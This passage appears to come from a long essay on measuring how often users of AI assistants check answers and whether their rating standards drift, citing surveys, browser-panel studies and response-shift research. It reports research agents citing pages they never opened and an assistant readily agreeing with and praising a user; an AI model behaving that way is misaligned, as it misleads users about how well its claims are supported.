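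The search engine that deliberately showed some users worse results is a precedent, but those users saw a list and could skip the bad ones. A planted mistake in a chat answer is harder to avoid, because the assistant presents it as the answer. The company may also be liable for the consequences. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. A company that had planted the mistake would presumably have an even weaker defence.

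A safer option is to study mistakes that the assistant makes by itself. Experts could search a random sample of past answers for mistakes and count how many the users had corrected. That would give k × d × v for real mistakes in people's own tasks, without misleading anyone on purpose. The company would have to ask the other users whether they had missed the mistake or noticed it and said nothing, and it should then give them the correct answer.

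## Checks made outside the chat

A chat log doesn't show the checks a user makes elsewhere unless the user comes back and reports the result. Suppose the shop owner asks an assistant whether she has to charge sales tax on a gift voucher. She can check the tax office's page, or ask a second assistant or her accountant. She can also follow the advice and learn from a letter months later that it was wrong. If she asks for a script instead, she can run it on a month whose total she already knows.

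Researchers can find some of them in other data, though each kind of data has its own bias:

| Check | Where it can show up | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a source | Clicks on the assistant's links, browser tracking | Link counts miss pages that users find themselves, and people who accept tracking may be unusual |
| Asking a second assistant | Browser tracking, surveys | Tracking may show the visit but not the question |
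| Asking a colleague | Surveys, diaries | People forget, or want to seem careful |
| Running code | Coding agents' logs, test records | Agents run tests unprompted, and users run code elsewhere |
| Acting on the advice | Later surveys, bug reports, refunds | Only faults that cause noticeable trouble appear, often months later |

Most of the published figures concern the first row.

### What people say they click

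In July 2026, the Association of Online Publishers, a UK trade body, released a survey of 1,000 people by the polling company Ipsos. Reeves (2026), writing for the association in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports that 26 percent of ChatGPT users would click at least one link to a media site in an answer. The figure was 34 percent for a Google search with an AI Overview (a summary on the results page) and 37 percent for AI Mode, Google's chat interface.

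The Brussels Times wrongly gives the 34 percent as the figure for AI Mode. It adds that 41 percent would click in a search without AI, which fits Reeves's statement that an Overview makes people 18 percent less likely to click. The newspaper also describes the 26 percent as people who click to verify the answer, but Reeves doesn't say why they would click.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports a much larger survey, with a more encouraging result. Across 27 countries and territories, 4 percent of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 percent for search engines. But only 9 percent of respondents used chatbots for news, so the share among those users was roughly 44 percent.

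### What browsers record

Recorded clicks are much rarer. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), 900 US adults shared their browsing data from March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15 percent of visits to a Google results page without an AI summary. When the page had a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1 percent.

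The 8 and 15 percent come from different kinds of search. Google showed a summary for 60 percent of queries that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8 percent of one- or two-word queries. Someone who types the name of a bank probably wants its website and will click the link to it regardless of what else is on the page. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to find out what each page had contained. If a result had disappeared by then, a click on it would have counted as leaving Google for another site.

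A randomised experiment avoids the first of these problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had about 1,000 people install a browser extension and followed them for two weeks. For a random group, the extension hid the Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. In searches where Google would have shown an Overview, this group made 0.61 clicks per search, while those who saw the Overview made 0.38, a reduction of 38 percent that Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8 percent. In other searches, the two groups clicked about equally often.

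The two groups reported being equally satisfied with Google and finding information equally easily. Over 95 percent either hadn't noticed a change or weren't sure. A change to the page can therefore make similar users with similar questions click far less often, so a fall in clicks doesn't have to mean that people have become more trusting or more careless.

The two studies also show how much a recorded rate depends on the method. In the experiment, 28 percent of searches with an Overview led to at least one click on an outside site, about three times Pew's share. Agarwal and Sen followed only desktop Chrome users with a fairly active browsing history. Their extension recorded clicks directly, while Pew inferred them from the next address visited.

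### Why the stated and recorded figures differ

Part of the gap arises because the survey counts people and the browser panel counts visits. If everyone clicks a link in 1 percent of the summaries they see, and sees 30 summaries a month, the chance that a person clicks at least once in the month is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26 percent. A survey that counted everyone who clicked at least once that month would report 26 percent, and a browser panel would report 1 percent, even if everyone answered the survey truthfully.

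Survey respondents may also imagine a more serious question than the ones they usually ask. Someone who pictures an answer about a war may honestly expect to open the source, but her searches that week may be about opening hours. The Reuters Institute warns that people misremember what they did and tend to give answers that make them look good, but neither problem affects a browser panel.

These errors can change which kind of search appears to get more clicks, as well as how many it appears to get. In the UK survey, people expected to click more often in AI Mode than in a search with an Overview. Agarwal and Sen assigned a third group to use AI Mode for all their searches. This group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 for people using Google as usual. The comparison is weak because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or bypassed AI Mode, but those who remained were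 presumably the ones who minded it least.

People sometimes check a chatbot's answers more often than they say they do. *The Decision to Verify* used a browser extension to track 199 people as they answered six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. The researchers then asked them how they had decided whether to trust it, and from the replies classed 33 people as always checking and 115 as checking under certain conditions. The extension recorded 82 people opening a page outside any AI tool for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some. Many people who described themselves as selective were probably checking everything or nothing.

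The experiment encouraged checking by putting a search button below each answer and paying ten pence for each correct reply. Most people who started the survey gave up when they learned they had to install the extension. The 82 are therefore a poor guide to how many people check every answer at home. Researchers could measure the gap properly by asking people in a browser panel how often they had opened sources in the past week, then comparing their answers with their browsing records for that week.

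### What a click leaves out

People usually click search results to get the information on the page rather than to check something. Even among people who click from chatbots to news, 51 percent told the Reuters Institute they wanted more detail. Checking was a more common reason for clicking from a chatbot than from a search engine or social media, so a click from a chatbot is probably somewhat better evidence of doubt.

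A click also doesn't show that the user read the source or compared it with the answer. Agarwal and Sen measured how long people stayed on the sites they opened and how often they left quickly, and found no difference between people who saw Overviews and those who didn't. Visit length can rule out reading when a visit lasts two seconds, but a user who stays for two minutes may have checked the claim or read something else on the page.

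Carefully comparing a chatbot's answer with another source can fail too. One question in *The Decision to Verify* was which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. The right answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela. Wikipedia's article on the most biodiverse countries also ranked Venezuela above Colombia, so it would have seemed to confirm the chatbot's answer to any participant who checked it. The researchers think that many participants stopped once a single source agreed with the chatbot.

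Counting clicks also misses lighter checks, such as hovering over a reference, which often opens a short preview. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. The students hovered over references more often than they clicked them. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking. These figures are rough because there were so few students, and a cursor can cross a link by accident. But a user can learn something useful from a preview without clicking, such as that the source is a ten-year-old blog post.

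Some users seem to judge an answer only by the name of its source. Reeves (2026) reports in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* that, in the UK survey, more than 90 percent of people trusted an answer when they completely trusted the source it cited, compared with around 10 percent when they completely distrusted the source. This check is quick, and sensible if the source supports the answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that six models included at least one citation in 85 to 98 percent of answers when told to cite their sources, but it also cites earlier research in which citations often failed to support the claims beside them.

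### Do verification buttons restore scepticism?

An assistant could make checking easier by offering a way to do it next to the answer. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and got false information in reply, written in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

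*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment with four conditions: no verification feature, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, a button that participants could press to check whether evidence supported the answer, and a button that they had to press before going on. The conversational style made people trust the false answers more. The warning icon alone didn't help, and trust fell only among people who pressed a button. When the check was optional, nearly half of the participants used it.

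So the tool made people more sceptical when they used it. Those who chose to press the button may already have had doubts, so the required button is a better test, because trusting people had to press it too. The experiment is less informative about whether people became better judges. Every answer was false, so a button that made users doubt everything would have looked just as successful. Researchers would have to include correct answers and see whether people still believed them.

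Each participant also saw only one answer. Nearly half used the button, which is a high rate, but the button was new and the question was about health. The rate might be much lower after a few hundred answers about everyday topics such as recipes and emails.

Such a button helps a company by putting checks into its own records. But the records can then show more checking when users have only changed how they check. If the shop owner used to read the tax office's page and now presses the button instead, the company sees the new check but not the one it replaced, which may have been better.

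### When users open fewer sources

Suppose clicks on an assistant's sources fall by half in a year. The assistant may have taken over the work of finding the relevant passage. If it quotes the tax office's sentence about vouchers, the shop owner may see no need to open the page. In that case, the drop should be mostly in answers that quote their sources, and experts who compare a random sample of citations with the original pages should find that more of them support the answer than a year before.

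An assistant that cites a page has often not opened it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) counted how often AI research agents opened the pages they cited:

| System | Cited links that the system opened |
|---|---|
| Sol | 16–30% |
| Luna | 9–19% |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.1–3.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.2–2.3% |

The ranges cover different sets of questions. These systems cited mostly from search results, which can contain the relevant sentence, so a claim may be correct even if the system never opened the page. But an agent that has seen only an extract can miss an exception later on the page. Another agent, QUEST, visited its sources much more often but saw only passages selected to match what it was looking for. Users who stop opening sources because they assume the assistant has read them are often relying on a check that didn't happen.

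Or users may *check only the claims where a mistake could do serious harm*. If so, clicks should stay steady for questions about medicine, tax or contracts and fall for questions about film casts. *The Decision to Verify* doesn't test this, because every question there was worth the same ten pence. Participants were more likely to open non-AI pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but no more likely to open them when the chatbot's answer was wrong. People who use such hunches to decide what to check may save time without catching more errors per check.

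Publishers' traffic records offer a rough test of whether people check AI answers more in some subjects than in others. Google sent eight large UK publishing groups 7.1 percent fewer visits in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, according to Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*. Visits to how-to articles fell by 52 percent for finance and business and by 54 percent for food and drink. A mistake about a pension usually does more harm than a mistake in a recipe, so selective checking should have produced a larger gap. Visits to health pages, however, rose by 7 percent. I wouldn't put much weight on either result, since most of these visitors weren't checking an AI answer, and many people in the UK look for tax advice in January, when their returns are due.

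The third possibility is that users have moved their checking to another tool. In *The Decision to Verify*, 72 percent of participants opened at least one outside page, but they reached only 1 percent of the non-AI pages they visited through links in the chatbot's answers. A company that counted clicks on its own links would have missed nearly all of this checking. About 41 percent of participants used another AI tool at least once, counting Google's summaries. The search button probably drew people away from the chatbot's links, so the 1 percent may be unusually low.

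If users have moved their checking outside the chat, a browser panel should show more searches on the same subject, or more visits to other assistants about it, within minutes of a chat. Total searches are too crude a measure, because they can fall while checking increases. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes evidence that people who adopt chatbots make fewer web searches. Suppose someone used to make 100 searches a month, now takes 60 of those questions to a chatbot, and checks ten of the answers on Google. Her searches fall from 100 to 50, although ten of the 50 are checks she never made before.

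Users can also check answers inside the chat instead of elsewhere. Participants who trusted chatbots more were more likely to send messages to the chatbot and less likely to consult anything else. In the Reuters Institute's survey, a third of the people who use chatbots for news had asked one to judge how reliable a source was. Checks like these would appear in the log as more follow-ups. Asking the same chatbot is a weaker check than consulting an independent source, because a chatbot that misread a page once may misread it again. Asking a second assistant is better, though it may have learned from the same faulty Wikipedia article.

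Finally, *checking may have stopped*. If so, clicks, previews, related searches and visits to other assistants should all fall for the same people and the same kinds of question, including those where a mistake would matter most. Anyone who counts only clicks can easily miss this change. In the clarifying-question experiment, the drop in opened sources wasn't statistically significant, although participants let more mistakes through.

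In the UK survey, about a quarter of people who used AI Mode once a month finished their search there, compared with almost 40 percent of daily users. This may mean that people check less as they get used to it. Reeves reads the difference as complacency, but daily users may ask simpler questions, or may use AI Mode daily because they were easily satisfied to begin with. Some of those who stopped there may also have rejected the answer, since people who completely distrusted the cited source were about as likely to stop (35 percent) as people who completely trusted it (32 percent).

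The damage from unchecked answers would be better evidence, where researchers can trace it. If users have stopped checking, a larger share of the assistant's mistakes should be discovered late, through failed programs, returned goods and amended tax forms, whereas that share should stay level or fall if the assistant or another tool now checks the answers well. The shop owner's accountant would be among the first to notice a change in late discoveries. Some users also change their rating of an answer after finding a mistake this way.

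## Users' own reports and later ratings

Researchers can also ask users what they wanted from a conversation and whether they got it. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) had 26 students at a university in the northeastern United States do this for two weeks. The students used ChatGPT as usual. When a conversation seemed worth reflecting on, they clicked a browser extension and filled in a short form with their purpose, how the conversation had gone, a rating from 1 to 5 and a link to the full conversation. They sent in 206 reports, 194 of which still had a working link.

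The average rating was 4.19, and 80 percent of the conversations got a 4 or 5, so the scores were about as favourable as ChatGPT's thumbs ratings. Two of the researchers then read each student's notes alongside the conversation and found that 23.1 percent of the conversations had failed to meet the student's goal. They counted a failure only if the student's note or rating pointed to one, so the students knew about all of these failures.

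Low ratings would have revealed few of them. Only 12 conversations got a 1 or 2, so students must have given at least 33 of the 45 failed conversations a 3 or higher. The rating also depended on the kind of failure:

| What went wrong | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts gave nothing usable | 10 | 2.60 |
| ChatGPT misunderstood the request | 15 | 2.80 |
| The student was dissatisfied for unclear reasons | 11 | 3.18 |
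| ChatGPT got facts wrong | 7 | 3.57 |
| Nothing | 149 | 4.54 |

(The other two failures were a task ChatGPT couldn't do and a search that found few useful sources. Both got a 4.)

Students gave lower ratings to misunderstandings than to false facts. A misunderstanding wastes the user's time immediately, but a false fact may do no harm until later, and the user may never notice it. Ojewale and colleagues suspect that some students missed some of the errors, so they treat seven as a minimum.

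One student sent 16 follow-ups, gave the conversation a 4, and wrote in the form that the answers were wrong about a tenth of the time. Nothing in the conversation suggested a failure. A form can reveal a silent failure like this one only if the student notices it. A student who believes an invented reference will report a success, so the true failure rate among these conversations was probably above 23.1 percent.

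### Follow-ups and failure

Ojewale and colleagues found that conversations with at least one follow-up failed 30.0 percent of the time, compared with 12.0 percent for those with a single message. Failed conversations averaged 6.1 user messages and the others 3.1, and the gap remained when the researchers limited the influence of very long chats. They conclude that a long exchange is a sign of difficulty rather than productive use.

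A follow-up is only a weak sign of failure, though. Of the conversations with follow-ups, 30 percent failed, compared with 23 percent of all conversations. About nine of the 45 failures had only one user message, so their logs contain no user reaction.

Students followed up in 69 percent of writing conversations and in the same share of those where they wanted a plan or advice. But seven of the 26 writing conversations failed, compared with three of the 26 about plans and advice. These numbers are tiny, but a company that compared the two tasks by their follow-ups would have seen no difference.

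The students also chose which conversations to report. The researchers had encouraged them to report one a day, and they sent in a little over half that many. Few people would bother to report a quick success, such as a correct conversion of ounces to grams. If most of the missing conversations were like that, the failure rate in everyday use was lower than 23.1 percent, and the real contrast between short and long conversations was larger than 2.5. The students also had instructions to leave out private conversations, which may have gone better or worse than the rest.

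Each student supplied about eight conversations on average, so one person's difficult coding project could noticeably change the figures. Ojewale and colleagues present the results as a demonstration of their tool, not as an estimate for students in general. They suggest that a later version could also automatically collect a random sample of conversations, which would show how much the students' choice of conversations had distorted the failure rate.

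### Retreating to easier tasks

One of the students got frustrated with ChatGPT and "resorted to simple tasks that I knew chatgpt could do well." When users switch to easier tasks like this, complaints become rarer even if the assistant hasn't improved.

Suppose a student gives an assistant ten hard tasks and ten easy ones each week. The assistant fails at 40 percent of the hard tasks and 5 percent of the easy ones, and the student complains about half of the failures. On average, the assistant fails 4.5 times a week and the student complains about 11 percent of the tasks. If the student switches to two hard tasks and 18 easy ones, the assistant fails 1.7 times a week and the student complains about 4 percent of the tasks. Complaints fall by more than 60 percent, although the student reads just as closely and demands just as much.

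To remove this effect, researchers have to compare requests of the same kind, as with the searchers who switched to easier queries after bad results. Following the same users over time isn't enough, because each person's mix of tasks changes. Grading a random sample of answers isn't enough either. Experts would correctly find that the share of faulty answers had fallen from 22.5 to 8.5 percent, but it would have fallen only because the student no longer asks for the things that the assistant gets wrong.

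Another student found ChatGPT's ideas "really generic" but thought this was inevitable, since it had little information about the person asking. Ojewale and colleagues counted the conversation as a failure. The student seems to have judged the ideas partly by what they thought ChatGPT could do. A user who thinks this way has little reason to complain, and may never learn that adding a few details to the request would have produced better ideas.

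The study can't show how common either reaction is, or whether the frustrated student went back to harder tasks the following month.

### Rating the same answer again two days later

Users give most ratings after reading an answer but before using it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked for a second rating later. Eight people installed a browser extension called BITE for two weeks. A language model sorted their conversations into subjects such as travel, shopping and homework. The extension asked for ratings straight away and also monitored their Gmail. If they opened an email, such as a booking confirmation, that was on the same subject as a conversation and shared enough words with it, the extension showed them the old answer and asked for new ratings. The email suggested that they might have followed the advice but didn't prove it.

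The extension recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. The ratings used five-point scales:

| Quality | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
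| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

All five averages worsened, but only the change in trust was statistically significant. Even if nothing had changed, five independent tests would produce at least one result this strong about one time in five. The results also depend on just eight people, and 69 percent of the recorded conversations were about homework. These results show that second ratings can differ from first ones, but not by how much for most users.

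The interviews are more informative about the causes. Some participants revised their opinion after acting on an answer. One woman followed a recipe that had looked fine, but she needed YouTube to make sense of it and ended up with less food than she expected. She hadn't rated this conversation through the extension. Others changed their minds after an outside check. One participant confidently emailed her colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, and one of them told her the policy no longer applied.

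A third cause was the reminder itself, which showed participants their original question and the answer again, so they could reconstruct what they had wanted and what had resulted. This could also raise a rating. One man read several papers for a school project after his chat, then raised his scores for relevance and accuracy.

The woman with the workplace policy hadn't changed her standard. She wanted a correct answer both times and had discovered that the one she got was wrong. The woman with the recipe said the repeated surveys had made her more aware of how readily the assistant agreed with her, so she became more critical of its praise. She may have raised her standard or started to read more carefully, and she might have done neither without the study. Gebreegziabher and colleagues say they can't separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias, the tendency to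 think afterwards that one should have seen a problem all along.

### Fixed test answers

To find out whether users' standards have changed, researchers have to keep the answers the same and make sure that users haven't learned anything new about those answers in the meantime. They could save 60 answers from today's assistants to requests that the participants never made. Every six months, they would show the same participants some of these answers, unlabeled and mixed with new ones, and ask them whether they would accept each one as it is.

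The old answers can't get better, so if users accept more of them, they have either lowered their standards or are reading less carefully. Researchers could tell these apart by pointing out the faults to a random half of the participants. For example, they could note beside a travel plan that it allows only four minutes to change trains. If people accept more of the old plans even with such notes, they have lowered their standards, but if acceptance rises only without the notes, they are probably reading less carefully.

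A limited search found no study that used a test of this kind with assistant users. The closest work is about what distorts a single round of ratings. *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020) reports that numbers and text shown as reference points influenced people's ratings of chatbots, and that the effect was larger when people rated two qualities on the same screen. A test that runs for years should therefore show no example scores, present one question at a time and keep the same layout throughout.

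### Response shift in health surveys

Health researchers have studied how people's standards change for decades, and call it "response shift". According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, the term dates from a 1979 study of a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but said in interviews that the course had helped them. The researchers suspected that the course had changed people's idea of what counts as dogmatic.

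*Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research* (Sprangers and Schwartz, 1999) defines response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation. It can come from a change in the person's internal standards, their values, or their idea of what quality of life is. A chat user could change in all three ways. She might give a 4 to an answer she would once have given a 3, start to care more about brevity than detail, or come to think that an answer without sources isn't a proper answer. Only the first, the change in internal standards, is a change in how strict she is, so a test should include questions about particular qualities as well as overall acceptance.

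The researchers in the 1979 study proposed a remedy called the then-test. After the course, participants rated themselves as they were now and again as they had been before it. Both ratings should use the new standard, so the difference between them measures the change more fairly. *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life* describes the same method for patients six months after brain tumour surgery. The research nurse told them to judge their earlier health as they saw it now rather than try to recall their original scores.

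Patients can re-rate last year's pain only from memory, but chat users can reread the old answers word for word. Suppose a user gave last March's answers an average of 8 out of 10 and gives this March's answers an 8 too. If she rereads last year's answers and now gives them a 6, the assistant has improved by two points on her current scale. But she may have lowered the rating partly because she has since learned that one of the old answers was wrong. Having her rate answers to other people's requests avoids that problem.

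### Do ratings of fixed examples really move?

A study of cancer patients comes closest to a test with fixed answers. Korfage, de Koning and Essink-Bot (2007), in *Response shift due to diagnosis and primary treatment of localized prostate cancer*, used questionnaires in which men had rated short descriptions of urinary, bowel and erectile problems, which are side effects of treatment, before cancer screening. After their diagnosis, 52 of the men rated the descriptions again and judged the problems to be less bad than before. The change was clearest for erectile dysfunction, where it was moderate and very unlikely to be due to chance. The descriptions were the same, so the men's judgement must have changed.

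Other patients showed no such shift. For *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) had 100 people with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis rate 16 descriptions of hypothetical patients. Three to six months later, 93 of them rated the descriptions again. The researchers had chosen people whose doctors expected their health to change, which should have made a shift more likely. Individual ratings changed a lot, but they rose about as often as they fell, and only three of the 16 averages changed significantly. *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question* also found only small changes when patients rated the same descriptions again.

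Topp and colleagues advise caution about the whole method. In their results, the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 16 to 28 points on a scale from 0 to 100. For assistants, this suggests that one person's ratings are too unstable to show whether that person's standard has changed, though averages over many people may still be useful. If changes in ratings of old chat answers had a standard deviation of 22 points, the average change among 93 users would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. With 1,000 users it would be about 1.4 points, small enough to detect a gradual decline.

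### Correcting ratings with two old answers

Researchers can also use ratings of fixed examples to adjust other ratings. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) did this with "anchoring vignettes", short descriptions of invented people whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed their ruling party in a free election.

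Respondents also rated people described in vignettes, such as Moses, who has no clean water, can't vote and thinks that nobody in government cares. About 40 percent of the Chinese respondents rated themselves as having less say than Moses. When King and colleagues compared each respondent's self-rating with their vignette ratings, the order of the two countries reversed.

In the simplest version of the correction, a respondent rates two fixed examples, a low one (z₁) and a high one (z₂), and the rating to be corrected is y. The corrected score is

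(y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

A score of 0 means "as good as the low example", and 1 means "as good as the high one". Here is an invented case in which the same users rate a weak old answer, a strong old answer and the assistant's latest answers from 0 to 10:

| | Weak old answer | Strong old answer | Latest answers | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Second year, if users became more lenient | 5 | 8 | 7 | 0.67 |
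| Second year, if users became stricter | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1.33 |

If users became more lenient, ratings rose from 6 to 7, but the latest answers would have scored only 5.7 on the first year's scale, so the company would mistake a slight decline for an improvement. If users became stricter, the rating stayed at 6 even though the answers improved to the equivalent of 8.3 on that scale. The calculation needs two old answers because users can stretch or compress their scale as well as shift it.

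This version ignores random error, so a company should apply it to averages, not to single users. King and colleagues also developed a statistical model that allows for it. Both versions depend on two assumptions. People must judge the examples by the same standard as their own case, which is doubtful if they care less about a stranger's holiday than about their own. They must also see the same level of quality in each example, apart from random differences. A programmer may see a bug that other users can't. An answer from 2024 about the best phone to buy will look worse in 2026 even to someone whose standard hasn't changed, so a request to shorten a letter would be a safer test.

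### Memory and better systems

Users may remember the old answers. Someone who spotted a wrong date in the first round will look for it in the second, and so will seem stricter than before. Someone who remembers accepting an answer may accept it again to be consistent. Topp and colleagues say that learning from repeated ratings may have influenced their results.

Researchers could avoid this by dividing the 60 old answers into three sets of 20 and giving each user a different set in each of three rounds. Nobody would see the same answer twice, and if researchers assign the order at random, about a third of the users would judge each answer in each round. Researchers could not compare one person's two verdicts on the same answer, but that comparison was unreliable.

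Better systems can also raise people's standards. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 studies that used interviews and similar methods, links changes in patients' standards to comparisons with their own earlier health or with sicker people. Similarly, an assistant user who remembers the clumsy chatbots of 2023 may be pleased with an answer that disappoints someone who has just tried the newest model. When standards rise as fast as quality, the log doesn't show the improvement, but having people rate the same old answers again can reveal it, because those ratings will fall.

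Research on computer-generated speech shows that ratings depend strongly on what else people hear. For *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) collected samples from competitions held between 2008 and 2020 and had 304 new listeners rate them together. Within each competition, voices that had scored well the first time generally did so again, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.98. But the scores themselves changed, and in the competition where they changed most, the typical difference was 0.77 points on a five-point scale. Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the changes to the different context, though the listeners were also different.

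Later experiments also found that scores for synthetic voices shifted when the test included better or worse systems, according to *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, a summary by the Irish research centre ADAPT. A score that looks absolute is therefore partly a comparison with the other voices in the test.

This is a problem for a test that mixes old and new answers. As the new answers improve from year to year, the old ones will look worse, even if users would accept them just as readily in everyday life. This contrast could hide a fall in standards. Researchers could give some users a session with only old answers. If the old answers' ratings fall only in the mixed sessions, the cause is contrast and not a stricter standard.

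Even then, the test measures only the net change. Heavy use might make people more willing to accept mediocre answers while better systems make them more demanding. If the two effects were equal, ratings of the old answers would stay level. A company could try to separate them by keeping a random group of volunteers on an older model for six months while the others used the newer one, then asking both groups to rate the same old answers. A difference between the groups would show how much the better model had changed people's standards.
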